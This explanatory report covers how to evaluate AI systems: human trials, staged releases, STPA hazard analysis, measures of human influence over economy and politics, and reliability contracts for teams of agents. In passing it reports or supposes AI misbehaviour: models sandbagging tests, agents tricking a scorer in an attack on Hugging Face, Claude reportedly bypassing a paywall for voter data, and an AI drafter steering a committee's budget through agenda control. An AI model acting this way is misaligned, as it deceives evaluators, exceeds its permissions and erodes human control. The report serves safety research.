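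A standard rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group:

*n* ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the average success rate and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. A trial of this size detects a difference of *d* about 80% of the time. If about half of the participants succeed, detecting a 10-percentage-point difference takes 400 people per group, and detecting a 2-point difference takes 10,000. The Oxford medical-advice trial had about 300 people per group, which was enough to detect the failures it found because they were common.

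Trials would have to be very large to detect rare harms. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality in 0.076% of the conversations with Claude they studied. A trial would need more than 30,000 conversations in each group to detect a doubling of that rate. Trials of individuals also miss effects on everyone else. An assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town would look excellent in a trial with 50 diners, even if it left other people without tables. To measure these effects, researchers would have to give the assistant to everyone in some towns and nobody in others, which is slow and expensive.

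*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes using human-AI pairs to measure dangerous abilities as well. Researchers would measure *harmful capability uplift*, or how much more harm a person can do with the model than without it, instead of judging the model's answers. For example, if 10% of novices completed a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory procedure with a search engine and 25% completed it with a model, the uplift would be 15 percentage points. As in the Oxford trial, a model's own answers may be a poor guide to what people achieve with it. But the result depends heavily on who takes part, because a skilled attacker might get far more from the model than a novice would.

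The paper also warns that models can *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly in tests, and so hide a dangerous ability until after release. Adding people to the test does not solve this, because a model that recognised the trial could also give the participants poor help.

### Simulated populations

A simulation lets researchers study many people or agents without putting anyone at risk. They give copies of a language model different personalities and goals and let them interact in an artificial market or social network. Then they change a rule and run the simulation again. They can repeat the same bank run 100 times, which no trial could do.

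Whether the results predict real behaviour depends on what the copies represent. Bean and colleagues' simulated patients predicted the behaviour of real patients poorly. The troubled user in Kirgis and colleagues' conversations was also a language model, so the study is good evidence of how ChatGPT responded to that kind of user, but not of how many people have such conversations or what happens to them afterwards.

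Too little variety among simulated people can make a simulation wrong even if its average person is accurate. In a 1978 example from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, each of 100 people will join a riot once enough others have joined. The first person needs no others, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second joins, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the second person needed two others instead of one, the average would hardly change, but only the first person would riot. If all 100 were copies who each needed about 50 others, nobody would start.

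Simulations are more reliable when the real participants will also be AI agents. A simulated vending market of language models is a better guide to how AI sellers will behave than a simulated patient is to how real patients will, provided the models and instructions resemble those in use. The best check is to simulate a change whose result is already known, such as X's decision to boost its predicted replies for posts by friends, and see whether the simulation reproduces that result before using it on anything new.

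### Releasing a system in stages

Some failures appear only after release. In a *staged release*, a developer gives the system to a small share of users, collects incident reports, and expands access only while the incident rate stays below a limit set beforehand. This tests the system with real people in their usual surroundings, and with enough of them to find fairly rare problems. If the first 3,000 uses produce no incidents, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. At a million uses a day, a rate below 0.1% could still mean nearly 1,000 incidents daily.

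The calculation assumes that someone notices every incident. A voter who misses a deadline because of a chatbot may never find out why. Agents acting on other people's websites are even harder to track, because a website's owner may have no way to tell an agent's visit from a person's. Curi and Isenstadt (2026) report in *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* that, according to Anthropic, Claude obtained the data on its own initiative. Staff also have to recognise what they see, and OpenAI's staff failed to do so before the attack on Hugging Face.

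A small release can also be harmless when a full release would not be. In the earlier example of the housing ombudsman, 200 of 1,000 tenants complain without AI, 950 would complain with it, and the office can read 300 complaints. If a random tenth of the tenants get AI, the office receives 275 complaints and reads them all. The pilot looks like a success, since more tenants are heard and nobody waits. But once more than about 13% of tenants have AI, the office receives more complaints than it can read.

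Monitoring therefore has to continue after the last stage. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) argues for this in politics, so that policymakers and the public can understand how AI affects it and have a say. Monitoring by outsiders would also depend less on a developer's willingness to report its own failures.

### Hazard analysis for a triage assistant

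In fields where one incident can kill someone, engineers use *hazard analysis* to find out how a system could reach a dangerous state before it does. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, or STPA, is a version developed at MIT from Leveson's ideas. It treats safety as a problem of control, so it can identify possible accidents in which no part breaks.

In a hypothetical emergency department, arriving patients describe their symptoms to an AI assistant on a tablet. The assistant suggests one of five urgency levels, and a nurse confirms or changes it.

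The analysts begin with *losses*, which *E-LENS* (2025) describes as states unacceptable to the people with a stake in the system. For example, a patient might die because treatment came too late, or one group of patients might get worse care than another. They then list the *hazards*, states in which no loss has occurred yet but one could. A woman having a stroke in the waiting room is in a hazardous state even if a doctor happens to call her in time. They turn this hazard into a rule for the whole system: no patient may wait longer than is safe for their condition, and if one does, staff must find out and act.

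Next, the analysts draw the *control structure*, which sets out who can influence what, and what information comes back to them.

| Controller | What it influences | How | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | The nurse's decision | Suggests a level of urgency | Symptoms the patient typed |
| Nurse | The order of patients | Sets the level and rechecks patients | Vital signs and how the patient looks |
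| Managers | The nurse's working conditions | Decide staffing and time targets | Waiting times and complaints |
| Developer | The assistant | Releases updates | Nurses' corrections and incident reports |

One problem in the last column is that the developer learns when a nurse disagreed with the assistant, but not when both were wrong, because nobody reports what happened to the patient later.

The third step is to look for *unsafe control actions*. An action can be unsafe in four ways, and the analysts check each one for every controller. For the assistant, they might find these:

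| How an action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The assistant does not suggest urgent care for a patient with signs of a stroke |
| Someone takes it when it is harmful | The assistant suggests urgent care for a mild case, which takes the last free bed |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The assistant gives a level before the nurse has measured blood pressure, and the nurse skips the measurement |
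| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The assistant stops reassessing a patient after an hour, and the patient gets worse |

Finally, the analysts work out *causal scenarios*, the ways each unsafe action could happen or a safe action could fail to help. The assistant might miss a stroke because the model misjudged the symptoms, or because the patient left out a symptom, as many of the Oxford participants did. It might also give the right answer and have no effect.

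Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients have an emergency, and the assistant flags 90% of them along with 10% of everyone else. It will raise 18 true alarms and 98 false ones. A nurse who sees more than five false alarms for each true one may start to dismiss them, particularly if managers have cut staff because the assistant was supposed to save time. A better model would raise fewer false alarms, but the hospital could also ask the nurse to check one more symptom after each alarm, or keep enough staff on the shift to do so. A capability test would show the 90% detection rate, but not the number of false alarms, how the nurse responds to them, or how staffing affects that response.

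STPA lists scenarios to prevent or test, but it does not estimate how likely they are. If analysts draw the control structure incorrectly, the list will also be wrong.

### STPA for AI, and lessons from older disasters

Researchers have recently applied the method to people losing control of advanced AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that every AI in a system might operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) examines a deployed model whose abilities exceed what its safeguards can handle. One resulting rule is that the system must detect this mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. The rule is sensible but hard to follow, because it requires a reliable measure of the model's abilities, and a model that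 sandbags (deliberately underperforms when tested) would make that measure unreliable.

Both studies are analyses on paper, so they can't establish that AI systems designed this way have fewer accidents. STPA also grew out of work on machinery, which doesn't try to deceive its operators, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to trick a scorer. Analysts can add scenarios in which an AI falsifies the information its controllers receive, but they have to think of those scenarios themselves.

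Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), however, argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that before accidents such as the Challenger space shuttle explosion, people often knew the risks but their organisations did not act on them. (AUC is a common measure of how accurately a model classifies cases.) Some teams at NASA and its contractors knew that a rubber seal could fail in the cold. Boeing, under business pressure, argued to regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX-8 needed little further scrutiny because it had worked in a military tanker. The subsystem differed in important ways in the new aircraft, nobody explained these to the pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. Anyone who uses API results as evidence about a public chatbot is making the same kind of argument as Boeing.

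Kroll and colleagues also discuss a healthcare model that chose which patients should get extra care. Its developers were worried about bias, but used past spending as a measure of how ill people were. US healthcare spending had been lower for Black patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Kroll and colleagues mostly propose organisational remedies for such cases, such as senior safety staff, honest reviews after near misses, and rewards for "curmudgeons" who look for faults.

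They are wrong to go further and reject questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, which they think distract from real systems. A complete account of the Hugging Face incident has to include the habits that OpenAI's internal model picked up in training. The two STPA studies of loss of control also show that researchers can take such dangers seriously and still analyse the whole system.

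### Too costly and too specific?

Whole-system tests are expensive, and their results apply only to one hospital with one version of one model. The cost is less of a problem than it looks, at least for hazard analysis. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This judgement was made in hindsight and concerns the reliability of software services rather than AI, but four major incidents at Google would presumably cost more than the engineers' time.

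Language models could reduce the work further. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) uses them for the repetitive parts, such as drafting and linking the lists of hazards and unsafe actions. A hospital should be careful about letting a model find the hazards of an assistant built on the same model, since both would probably miss the same things.

Trials with people will stay expensive, and nobody can test every combination. A hospital choosing among four models, three screen designs, three staffing levels and two languages has 72 combinations. It could use hazard analysis to pick the few that look most dangerous, run automated tests on those, and keep the trials for the one or two it might adopt. Trials can also show whether an automated test is worth using elsewhere. Bean and colleagues' simulated patients failed this check on the task of naming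 conditions, because they did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

The complaint that results don't generalise is harder to answer. A figure from one setting may be useless in another, as with the sepsis and news tasks. The cause of a result carries over more often than the figure does. A designer who knows that patients leave out symptoms can make any triage assistant ask about them, even if the size of the benefit will vary between hospitals. And a hospital checking whether its own assistant is safe doesn't need the answer to apply to other hospitals.

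Test results need to stay valid over time, so any change to the model, its instructions or the staffing may call for another test. An average score may not be enough to show what changed. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy found that one update to Google's Gemini left its overall failure rate roughly unchanged while some harms became more common and others less common.

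## How can human influence over the economy and politics be measured?

If people lose influence slowly, no single event will mark the loss, and they may notice it only if someone has tracked their influence over time. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, RAND researchers Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to track it. Their model comes from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions together.

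A *decisive coalition* is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective decision, whatever everyone else wants. It is *minimal* if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are people.

### A committee with five seats

Suppose a town committee has five seats and decides by majority. Settling a question takes three members, so the minimal coalitions are the ten possible groups of three. The town then gives some of the seats to AI systems.

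| AI seats | Size of minimal coalitions | All human | Mixed | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The size never changes, so tracking only size would miss the shift. With two AI seats, the people can still decide by themselves, but only if all three agree. With three, the AI systems can decide everything by themselves, and the people need support from at least one of them to decide anything.

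The count of all-human coalitions exaggerates how much influence people lose at first. Giving one of the five seats to an AI cuts the count from ten to four, a 60% drop, but people still hold four of the five votes.

The table also doesn't show how members vote. Suppose the committee has two AI seats that run on the same model and always agree, while each of the three people is equally likely to vote either way. The AI pair loses only if all three people oppose it, so it wins 87.5% of the time. Each person is on the winning side 62.5% of the time, compared with about 69% if all five members voted independently. Two AI systems that often disagreed would have less power, but the table would look the same. An auditor therefore needs the voting records as well as the list of seats.

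### Three routes, and one that leaves the seats alone

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways AI can erode people's collective influence. In one, *human disenfranchisement*, fewer people take part in decisions. If the town abolished two of its five seats and left three people, any two of them could decide. Every minimal coalition would still be all human, but its size would fall from three to two. In another, *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems gain decision-making power, as in the table, which changes the composition of minimal coalitions but not their size. Tracking both size and composition would detect both changes.

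In *agenda control*, AI influences which options people get to choose from. Boudreaux, interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), calls this the most subtle route, because people would not know about the options the AI left out.

To see how much power this can give, suppose five people each run a department and share a budget of 100 equally. An AI system has no vote but drafts every proposal, and its objective favours spending on a data centre. It makes three proposals in a row.

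| | A | B | C | D | E | Data centre | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | |
| Proposal 1 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 37 | A, B, C |
| Proposal 2 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 76 | A, D, E |
| Proposal 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 96 | B, C, D |

Each proposal passes by three votes to two because it gives three members slightly more than they had just before. All ten possible three-member majorities consist entirely of humans throughout the voting, yet all five members end up with almost nothing.

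Real legislators might be less short-sighted than these five members, but foresight may not protect them. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) models a legislature whose members anticipate later proposals. The person who sets the agenda can keep making new proposals but can't commit to them in advance. She still gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever policy was in force at the start. The theorem requires a condition on preferences that holds, for instance, when legislators divide up money.

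The theorem isn't about AI. The danger comes from an AI system that has its own objective and controls what comes to a vote. An assistant that drafts whatever the members request would not have this power, and members are also better protected if they can make their own proposals.

A count of seats doesn't reveal agenda control, so an auditor has to look at what the AI discarded. The auditor could show the committee a random sample of discarded options alongside those the AI forwarded, and see how often members prefer a discarded one. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override the AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles.

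Moon and Boudreaux's model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. That coalition could be an AI system with the final say on everything, but it could also be a human dictator, or five people who must all agree. People can also lose control before the end state. With three AI seats, the AI systems can outvote the people on everything, but the committee still has ten minimal coalitions. The end state is therefore a useful warning only if we also know who belongs to the coalition.

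RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new models might affect human decision-making. Such an audit would need to examine particular uses, because one organisation might give a model a vote while another uses the same model to summarise documents.

### Indicators for a whole society

Nobody can list all the positions of influence in an economy or a culture. Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that people could gradually lose influence, propose indicators for both. Some could use existing data, but others would require new kinds of reporting.

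| Area | Indicator | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of income | Long official series |
| Economy | AI's share of income | Related figures on investment and adoption |
| Economy | Major company decisions made mainly by AI, and AI spending without supervision | Companies would have to record and report them |
| Culture | Share of widely read or watched content made mainly by AI | Researchers would need reliable labels or detection |
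| Culture | Relationships with AI and its influence on users | Partial, such as the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations |
| Politics | Complexity of legislation | Researchers can calculate it from published laws |
| Politics | AI's role in law, policymaking and security | Partial, such as Schmitz's figures on complaints to public bodies |
| Politics | Whether democratic methods still affect outcomes | Researchers can compare public opinion with policy, but cause is hard to establish |

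Kulveit and colleagues want AI's share of GDP to be a separate category from labour and capital, which would be difficult to calculate. Suppose a clerk produces work worth $60,000 a year alone and $100,000 with an AI system that could produce nothing without the clerk. The AI contributed $40,000 if its contribution is what the firm would lose without it, but nothing if its contribution is what it could produce alone. Statisticians would have to choose a rule, and the trend in AI's measured share might depend on their choice.

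*The Agentic Economy* (2026) compiles public data on AI investment, adoption by firms, robots, energy demand and shifts in the labour market. These data help show how far AI has spread. But the paper does not estimate AI's effect on GDP or employment, and a firm may adopt AI without letting it decide anything important.

The complexity of legislation is easier to calculate but harder to interpret. Kulveit and colleagues propose it as a proxy for whether people can understand the law. But a long law may be clear, and an AI system that explains laws well could help citizens understand more of them even as they become more complex.

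They also recommend tracking connections between the areas, such as AI's role in lobbying, which turns money into political influence. Separate indicators for the economy and politics could each change slowly while the link between them grew stronger.

### What labour's share can and cannot show

Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income (the total earned from production, including wages and profits) in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). According to the article, 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers receive less than half of this income.

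This is not quite right, because the official annual series, *Shares of gross domestic income* in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, gives a share of 49.5% for 1929. If the annual figure for 2026 stays below half, it will be the first since 1929, not the first on record.

The share was similarly low in 1929, when many more Americans worked for themselves on farms or in small shops. The series counts only employees' compensation, so it left out what these people earned from their work. Self-employment can't explain today's low share.

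More recent figures from FRED show a decline that began before today's AI was in wide use:

| Year | Employees' share of gross domestic income |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 53.0% |
| 2022 | 51.7% |
| 2023 | 51.5% |
| 2024 | 51.4% |
| 2025 | 50.9% |

The share fell 2.1 points over these four years, with 1.3 points of that fall coming between 2021 and 2022. OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022, so chatbots are very unlikely to have caused that part. The share then fell slowly for two years and faster after 2024. AI may have contributed to the recent fall, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

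The long-term fall in labour's share of US national income has other possible explanations. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Barr, a Federal Reserve official, said in a speech that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. *US workers’ share of GDP falls to record low* (Sunil, 2026) points to automation, globalisation and weaker unions.

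Barr's percentages are higher because they come from a different measure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that labour's share was 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This series covers non-farm businesses and excludes government, non-profit organisations and households. Kulveit and colleagues' figure of about 60% comes from another source. Comparing it with the latest 49.6% would suggest a large fall, but much of that fall would come from the change of definition.

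Even a single series can change after publication. The Bureau first announced a record low of 52.8% for the second quarter, in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It later described 53.0% as the lowest on record, so it must have revised the second-quarter figure up by about 0.2 points or more. By comparison, the annual share of gross domestic income fell by only 0.1 points between 2023 and 2024. A new low in one quarter is therefore weak evidence by itself, although several years of decline are harder to dismiss.

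Labour's share can also fall without AI replacing anyone. Suppose an economy earns 100, of which employees get 51. If a chipmaker then earns an extra 3 in profit from an AI boom, and nobody's job or pay changes, labour's share falls to 51/103, or 49.5%. In the actual economy, labour's share was at a record low, but hourly pay still rose by 1.0% after inflation over the year to the third quarter, while output per hour rose by 2.1%.

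Labour's share of income can also stay the same while people lose influence. If a bank replaced 1,000 clerks with AI and paid the savings to 50 executives as salaries, labour's share would not change, even though the bank would depend on far fewer people. Labour's share measures income, so it is a poor guide to who makes decisions or whose cooperation the economy needs.

Researchers could get better evidence of AI's role by comparing otherwise similar industries that adopted it at different times. If labour's share of income fell soon after each industry adopted AI, but not in industries that had yet to adopt it, AI would be a more likely cause. The comparison would still miss effects that spread between industries, such as displaced clerks competing for jobs elsewhere.

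### Can an institution still correct its mistakes?

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, propose a measure closer to everyday decisions. Before counting faster work as progress, safety reviews would ask whether an AI system improves or weakens an institution's ability to notice and correct errors. This includes whether staff can trace how a decision was made, whether the people affected can challenge it, and whether experts can overrule it.

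Suppose a benefits office decides 10,000 claims a year. Its staff get 500 wrong, and reviews and appeals correct 80% of these, so 100 wrong decisions stand. The office then introduces an AI system that gets only 200 wrong. But reviewers have less time and applicants can't tell why their claims were refused, so the office corrects only 30% of the mistakes. That leaves 140 wrong decisions, more than before, even though the AI is more accurate than the staff.

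Kasneci and Kasneci suggest measuring how long an institution takes to detect and recover from mistakes, and what fraction of seriously wrong outputs it corrects before anyone acts on them. They also suggest counting reports of near misses, where an error almost caused harm. More reports could mean the system is getting worse or staff are getting better at reporting, so this count needs a separate check on how many errors occurred.

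They warn of "fictional human oversight", where a person formally reviews decisions but lacks the time, information or authority to change them. The rate at which people override the AI can't always reveal this. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 AI drafts, 20 of them wrong. If one office overrides all 20 wrong drafts and the other overrides 4 wrong drafts and 16 good ones, both have an override rate of 2%.

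An auditor could tell these offices apart by planting errors, as Kasneci and Kasneci also propose. If the auditor slipped 50 wrong drafts into each office's work, the careful office would catch nearly all of them, and the other would catch about 10. The auditor would have to remove any that got through before they affected a real applicant.

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* is a perspective piece with no new data, so it can't show how often AI weakens institutions in this way. But one office can collect most of these figures itself, without deciding how much influence people should have over the whole economy.

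### Baselines and targets

Even an accurate measure of human influence doesn't establish how much influence people should have. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that researchers lack an outside reference point for judging how well many social systems serve people. Using 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release, as a baseline would treat that year's institutions as the ideal, though many people had little say in them.

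*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale from 0, where people have no meaningful influence, to 1, where they have strong influence. It notes that scoring requires judging which kinds of influence matter, and that the scale doesn't specify how people share that influence. A country with a human dictator might score well if the question is whether humans or AI are in charge, but badly if it is whether most citizens have a say. Separate figures for different groups would be more informative than one score for humanity.

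Once a measure becomes a target, people can meet it without achieving its purpose. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure. A rule that every decisive coalition must include at least one person would limit the five-seat committee to two AI seats. But the town could follow that rule and still fill the other seats with people who approved whatever the AI recommended. Similarly, officials could meet a minimum override rate by rejecting drafts at random.

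Unannounced tests with planted errors are harder to cheat, because an official who doesn't know which drafts contain errors has to check them all. But they measure only whether people can recognise a bad answer. An official might catch every planted error and still never see the options that an AI removed from the agenda.

### Delegation that people want and can reverse

Counting the decisions people make can understate their influence. A committee might reasonably let AI handle parking permits so that its members have more time for schools. People would then make fewer decisions, but they might have more control over what they care about. Sharma and colleagues similarly distinguish deferring to an AI from being disempowered by it. Boudreaux says AI has increased his agency by letting him build apps and simulations, but he writes down his own ideas before asking a model because he worries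 that he will tend to accept its answer.

Asking whether people could take the decisions back is better than asking whether they are happy with the arrangement, since users gave higher ratings to conversations with Claude that had more potential to disempower them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it.

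Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to reverse a loss of control. AI systems that held power would have to agree to give it back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from many connected institutions could be very costly. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, and keep the expertise and procedures needed to do so.

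A hospital could test how well it works without its AI triage assistant by switching the assistant off for a day, with extra staff ready to step in, and comparing waiting times and mistakes with those on a normal day. If nurses could handle 90% of the usual number of patients in the first drill but only 60% two years later, the hospital's ability to work without the assistant would be declining, even if the assistant had worked perfectly throughout. The drill would be less informative for a government whose AI systems controlled the off switch, because it would test people's skills but not whether the systems would give up power permanently.

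Even if each institution passes such a test separately, they might not all be able to go back to working without AI at once. Ten hospitals might each pass by calling in the same 20 agency nurses. If all ten had to switch off their AI assistants on the same day, there would be enough nurses for only one of them.

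## How can teams of people and AI agents be designed to keep their rules?

An organisation can decide how its staff and AI agents divide their work, what each can see, and who can stop the work. These choices matter because a team can break a rule that each of its members would have kept alone. The hypothetical job below goes wrong in an ordinary way.

### A warning sent to the wrong homes

An energy supplier wants to send a letter to 2,000 households that are more than 90 days behind on their bills, warning that it may cut off their power. Its one firm rule is that nobody on its medical register, which lists customers who rely on electrical equipment such as dialysis machines, may receive this letter. Sixty of the households are on the register.

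A manager gives the job and the rule to a planning agent, which splits the work. It tells a data agent to list every account more than 90 days overdue, and a writing agent to draft a firm, polite letter. A reviewing agent checks the letter against consumer law. Once the manager has read five copies and approved the batch, a sending agent posts the letters.

All 60 registered households get the warning, although the data agent, writer, reviewer and sender all followed their instructions. The planner knew the rule but did not pass it on. The reviewer saw a lawful letter and had no reason to ask who would receive it. The manager's check was unlikely to help either, because there is an 86% chance that five random letters include none of the 60, and even if one did, the letter wouldn't show that the household was on the register.

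### The same job with safeguards

This time the planner copies the rule and the reason for it into every sub-task. The data agent removes registered households from its list, and the reviewer checks the recipients as well as the wording. The best evidence for this measure is indirect, because the written safety requirements that helped Srinivasan and colleagues' teams on the sepsis task were in one shared document, not repeated in each instruction. Copying every company policy into every sub-task would probably make the rule that matters easy to miss, so the supplier should copy only the few rules it must not break.

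The data agent matches households to the register by account number. Six of the 60 have moved house and have new numbers, so they stay on the list. A reviewer that ran on the same model and used the same numbers would probably miss them too. The supplier therefore has a different model compare names and addresses, and it finds five of the six.

Good evidence supports changing the model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) ran 18,000 test jobs in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents were copies of one Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the jobs where either failed. Replacing one copy with a different model significantly weakened the link between their failures, but choosing a replacement from another company didn't significantly weaken it further. The supplier may therefore gain little by insisting on a second vendor. Changing the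 reviewer's source of information also matters, because even an excellent reviewer can't find a missing household if it sees only the data agent's summary.

Five errors in one list suggest there are more. The sending agent can't post anything until the supplier's officer for vulnerable customers releases the batch. She holds it and has the data agent redo the matching by address and telephone number, which finds the sixth household. The safety lead that helped Srinivasan and colleagues' coding teams had similar authority.

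The officer should not report to the manager, who has a target for collecting debts. Suppose half a day's delay costs £2,000 and the supplier would pay £50,000 to avoid breaking the rule. Holding the batch is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a breach is above 4%. A manager whose bonus depends on the debts collected bears the cost of the delay but little of the cost of a breach, and will want to release the letters even when the chance of a breach is much higher than that.

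The supplier also has to limit what its agents can do in combination. The register contains health information, so the writing agent has no access to it. But if the writer can see both the original list of 2,000 households and the cleaned list of 1,940, it can compare them to identify the 60 households that were removed. A check of the writer's access to the register would not reveal this. The supplier has to work out what the writer could infer from everything it can read or receive from other agents, and give the writer only the cleaned list. Likewise, no agent that can edit the list should also be able to release it.

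Training models to deal with other agents is mostly a job for developers. Anthropic finds that today's agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with a defined request and result. They have trouble dealing with one another as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Better training might fix this, but training can also go wrong, as OpenAI suspects it did before the attack on Hugging Face. The supplier can avoid much of the problem by giving each agent a narrow job and a clear line of authority. It can also test whether the sender obeys a hold from the officer and ignores an urgent "go ahead" from the writer.

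### Promises that fit together

Engineers have a systematic way of designing such handovers, called *assume-guarantee reasoning*. Each part has a contract that guarantees a certain behaviour, provided that its inputs meet stated conditions. The supplier's contracts might look like this:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who keep the register | Customers have reported their equipment | The register is complete at 8 a.m. each day |
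| Data agent | The register is complete and less than a day old | No registered household is on the list |
| Writing agent | No registered household is on the list | Every letter is addressed to a household on the list |
| Sending agent | Every letter is addressed to a household on the list | It posts those letters and no others |

Each guarantee supplies the assumption in the next row, so if every part keeps its contract, no registered household gets a letter. The contracts also expose some failures. If the register is two days old, the data agent's assumption is false, and the agent should stop instead of producing a list that only looks clean. If the supplier replaces the writing agent, it can check the new agent against that agent's row of the table without re-examining the other contracts.

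Bhardwaj and colleagues set four conditions for joining two contracts. The first agent's output must be of a kind the next agent can accept. The first agent's guarantee, together with the handover rules, must imply the next agent's assumption. Neither agent may be forbidden to do something the other is allowed to do. And if the first agent makes a mistake and recovers, its output must still satisfy the next agent's assumption. They also separate hard rules, where one violation breaks the contract, from soft rules, where the agent has a limited time to correct a violation. The medical register would be a hard rule and the length of the letter a soft one.

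*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a single robot in a care home. A caregiver tells the robot to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone who is resting. The first layer checks the plan against the request and the home's policies before the robot looks at its surroundings. If the plan passes, the second layer checks it against the robot's sensor data. This layer blocks the visit to room 15, which is closed for a clinical procedure, and sets a speed limit for a dim corridor. The third layer controls the robot's movements from moment to moment.

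Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single layer can make such a system safe, because the information for each check becomes available at a different time. Whoever writes the plan, for example, can't know that room 15 will be closed. This is a good argument for checking three times, but a weaker one for building three separate components, since they accept that one component could do all the checks if it reproduced the three stages internally.

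They name teams of agents as an open problem. One difficulty is that assumptions can be circular. If a writer takes less care because a reviewer will catch its mistakes, and the reviewer takes less care because the writer is usually right, each contract may hold only if the other does. The supplier's table avoids this because work moves through it in one direction.

### How often does the whole chain hold?

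Language models keep their contracts only most of the time, so the supplier also needs a success rate for the whole team. The usual method is to multiply the parts' success rates, which assumes the parts fail independently. Suppose two copies of a model each keep their contract on 61% of jobs, a rate Bhardwaj and colleagues report for agents that share a model, and their failures have the 0.92 correlation measured in the main experiment.

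| | If failures were independent | With a correlation of 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents succeed | 37% | 59% |
| Both agents fail | 15% | 37% |

If both agents in a chain have to succeed, multiplying their success rates would make the supplier underestimate how often the chain succeeds, because the agents' failures fall on the same jobs and leave more jobs free of any failure. But if one agent reviews the other's work, harm gets through when both fail. That happens more than twice as often as the supplier would expect from multiplying their failure rates, so it would be too optimistic about its reviewer.

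It is always safe to assume the worst case, in which no two parts of the chain fail on the same job. The chain's failure rate is then the sum of its parts' failure rates. Three agents that each succeed on 90% of jobs will all succeed on at least 70% of them. For four agents at 75%, the guaranteed minimum is zero, which is correct but uninformative.

Bhardwaj and colleagues' certificate raises this minimum by using measurements of how often agents succeed together. Suppose each of three agents succeeds on 90% of jobs, and tests show that any two of them both succeed on 87%. Then agent A succeeds while agent B fails on 3% of all jobs, and A succeeds while agent C fails on 3%. Even if these are all different jobs, all three agents succeed on at least 84%. For bigger teams, a computer searches every pattern of success and failure that fits the measurements and reports the worst one.

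A limited number of test jobs gives only approximate rates, so the certificate uses a range for each one. The ranges are wide enough to contain all the true rates with a chosen probability, such as 95%. With at least that probability, the team's true success rate is at or above the certified minimum. The 95% is the confidence in that minimum, not the share of jobs in which the team succeeds.

The certificate can hold even if the agents' failures are related, but it assumes that the test jobs are independent of one another and come from the same mix as the real work. A certificate from the summer might therefore not hold for the supplier in winter, when different households fall behind. The certificate also applies only to the model versions and arrangement of agents that were tested, and it covers only what is in the contracts. A program can check whether a household is on the register, but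 a contract against letters that frighten people would be much harder to write.

In Bhardwaj and colleagues' data from a four-stage chain, the certified minimum was 24.6% when they used success rates for single agents and pairs, and 41.2% when they added groups of three. Neither figure is high enough for a supplier to rely on when sending disconnection warnings. The mathematics can't make an unreliable team reliable, but it is still useful because it would certify a higher minimum for more reliable agents.

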